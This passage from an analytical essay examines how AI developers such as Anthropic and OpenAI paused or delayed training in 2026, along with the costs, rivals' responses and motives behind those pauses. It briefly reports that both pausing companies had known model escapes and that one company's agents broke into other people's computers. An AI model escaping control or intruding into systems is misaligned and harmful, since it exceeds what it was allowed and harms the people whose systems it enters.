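| Anthropic, summer | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks | Perhaps half or more |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | 22% |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | At least 86% |

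The last column overstates how far each company fell behind, because each carried on with other work. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Critics replied that outsiders can't check the delay. Tech Trenches believes that the schedule changed in some way, but points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. However, Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus that it was delaying a model by more than a month, and a false statement there could have led to legal action.

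### Fourteen days

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he may lengthen the voluntary wait over time.

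How much progress a company loses under this rule depends on how useful the new model is. If the model would make research 20% faster than the old one did, going without it for 14 days loses a little under three days of progress at the old pace. If it would triple the pace, the loss is 28 days. The rule therefore slows a company very little while AI is a modest help, and much more once AI is doing most of the research. That is when Amodei most wants to slow things down, but also when a company would be most tempted to drop a voluntary rule.

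In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the offer pitiful. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and thinks Anthropic has offered to slow to about 85 when it needs to stop the car. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the takeoff of self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra "year or two" that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the danger, though the true delay would be shorter because other research would continue during each wait. By Amodei's own reckoning, then, what Anthropic has agreed to do alone is a small part of what safety requires.

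### What rivals did meanwhile

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, while OpenAI's training was at a standstill. When Anthropic put off its own pretraining in November, Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google said that the last of them, released on 18 November, ranked first on an index of coding agents.

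This is only weak evidence that restraint won't spread. Companies release models long after they start building them, so a launch in November shows little about how fast anyone was training that month. An 11-day pause also gives rivals hardly any time to respond. And in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower keeps racing until it draws level, whether or not it plans to slow down then.

Rivals copied some of Anthropic's less demanding steps. OpenAI matched the promise on evaluators within days. On 30 November it published a statement saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI set no threshold or timetable and named nobody to enforce the commitment. Agreeing to be inspected, or to avoid a disaster later, does little to weaken a developer's competitive position now.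 Through November, none of Anthropic's main rivals seems to have responded to its delay with a similar one.

Both companies with known escapes paused, while Google, which had reported nothing comparable, kept releasing models. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if caution can serve a developer's own interest, because developers would then respond to evidence about their own systems. But a company whose agents have broken into other people's computers has to respond whatever it believes about extinction.

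### What the pauses cost

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter, a rate that would more than quadruple revenue in a year. Growth had been faster before, though, and thezvi thinks the company struggled in comparison with OpenAI and others. The pause in new product features fell in that quarter and may have contributed. thezvi gives other explanations, including complaints about how Fable handles customers' data, several unpopular versions of Opus, and the quality of OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI had also paused some of its training that quarter, so the pauses alone can't explain why Anthropic did worse.

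Anthropic's position in the race didn't obviously suffer. Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index in September, a few weeks after the company announced its summer pause. The effect of the later delay can't be seen before 2027, when the postponed model would have been ready.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at $83, and on the morning of the announcement they rose about 8% to nearly $99. The rise is weak evidence that investors didn't mind, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its prospectus and index funds had to buy the shares that day. Amodei has complained of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

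The section on timing assumed that the risk of catastrophe is 15%, that a year of safety work halves it, that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as losing. Under those assumptions, a six-week delay cuts the risk from the developer's own AI to about 13.9%, while the risk from its rival's stays at 15%. For a developer with an even chance of winning, that reduction is worth about 0.06W, where W is the gain from winning. Each percentage point that the delay takes off its chance of winning lowers its expected value by about 0.018W, so it should accept the delay if it loses less than about three points. Anthropic might lose more or less than that. It has $131 billion in hand, according to thezvi, which is a cushion most firms lack. A small start-up would probably find the same delay much harder to survive.

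### Does talk of slowing down protect incumbents?

Some critics think that leading companies favour pacing because it would shut out newcomers. The warning that Fudenberg and Koh mention, about protecting established firms, comes from Doctorow and Horowitz, both writing in 2026. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, made a similar charge after Amodei's second essay. He said that regulation for companies that can afford large legal teams lets them write the rules and keep others out. He also objected that Amodei worried about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

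Tech Trenches argues that the combined burden of government tests, a resident evaluator and a wait of two or three months is bearable for a company that has just sold $81 billion of shares, but much less so for one still trying to catch up. It also reports that Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill that would have overridden some state safety rules, until the text leaked in October. An Anthropic policy lead then said the company would revise that part. Amodei now says that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed.

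Amodei has answers to the main charge. According to Lawfare, he has repeatedly said that regulation should spare smaller companies that aren't working at the frontier. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions if the government gains the power to block a model. Those safeguards partly address Le Pogam's objection about officials, although a government that wanted to favour a friend could probably still do so.

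Compliance would also add little to a challenger's costs. Scott Alexander estimates that safety rules and audits would add about 2% to the cost of a training run that already takes tens of billions of dollars. The effect of the waiting period is harder to judge. Anthropic's version applies only to a model that advances the frontier, so it slows the leading company and lets the others catch up. The law Amodei proposes would also cover developers near the frontier, which could hurt a challenger just as it was about to overtake the leader. If Congress wanted to avoid protecting incumbents, it could apply the wait only to the leader.

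The charge explains the companies' lobbying better than their pauses. An incumbent that wants to shut out rivals gains from a law that binds everyone, but pausing alone gives those rivals time. A pause could still be worthwhile if it built support for the law, though six weeks would be a fairly long delay to accept for that purpose.

### Other reasons to stop

The companies were planning to sell shares while warning about the danger. Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares on 1 June and called for a slowdown a few days later. It published its prospectus in October, listed in November and announced its delay eleven days after listing. Tech Trenches argues that the warnings are marketing but concedes that it can't prove anyone timed them. In September, Karpf doubted that a company in the lead should police itself at all. A reputation for care may well help to sell shares, but telling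 investors that safety work could slow the company relative to its competitors seems unlikely to raise the price.

They also faced legal risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic expects it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models and might not have adequate insurance. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, was investigating the leading developers. An official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September, and Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks (*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, 2026). After the government suspended Anthropic's models in June, any developer had reason to fear losing control of its timetable if it didn't act first.

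Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a broader worry from the prospectus, that a serious accident at any AI company could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic. This gives Anthropic a selfish reason to want the whole industry to be careful, whether or not it believes AI could cause human extinction. It is a weaker reason for Anthropic to slow down alone, since delaying its own model can't prevent an accident at OpenAI.

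All of these cases are compatible with the claim that caution can serve a developer's own interest, since lawsuits, regulators and frightened customers all affect that interest. They are much weaker evidence on whether fear of a catastrophe can hold a company back, because nearly every pause has a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI's September pause lasted about as long as its repairs, and its August pause ended just before a major launch. Anthropic's summer pause followed embarrassing incidents at the company.

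The record shows that a leading developer will sometimes slow down alone. It can't show whether slowing down benefited the developer, since nobody knows what would have happened otherwise, and all but one of these pauses lasted no longer than roughly a typical lead. The companies made the larger steps conditional on what their rivals did, as they would in a stag hunt, or in a prisoner's dilemma that they hoped a government would end.

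Anthropic's delay from November is the best candidate for unforced restraint. Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one prompted it, and the company may lose most of a normal lead as a result. But much of the work was meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that a company spends billions of dollars to produce. Even a company with no fear of catastrophe would want to protect them, and might accept a six-week delay to keep a rival from getting them for free.
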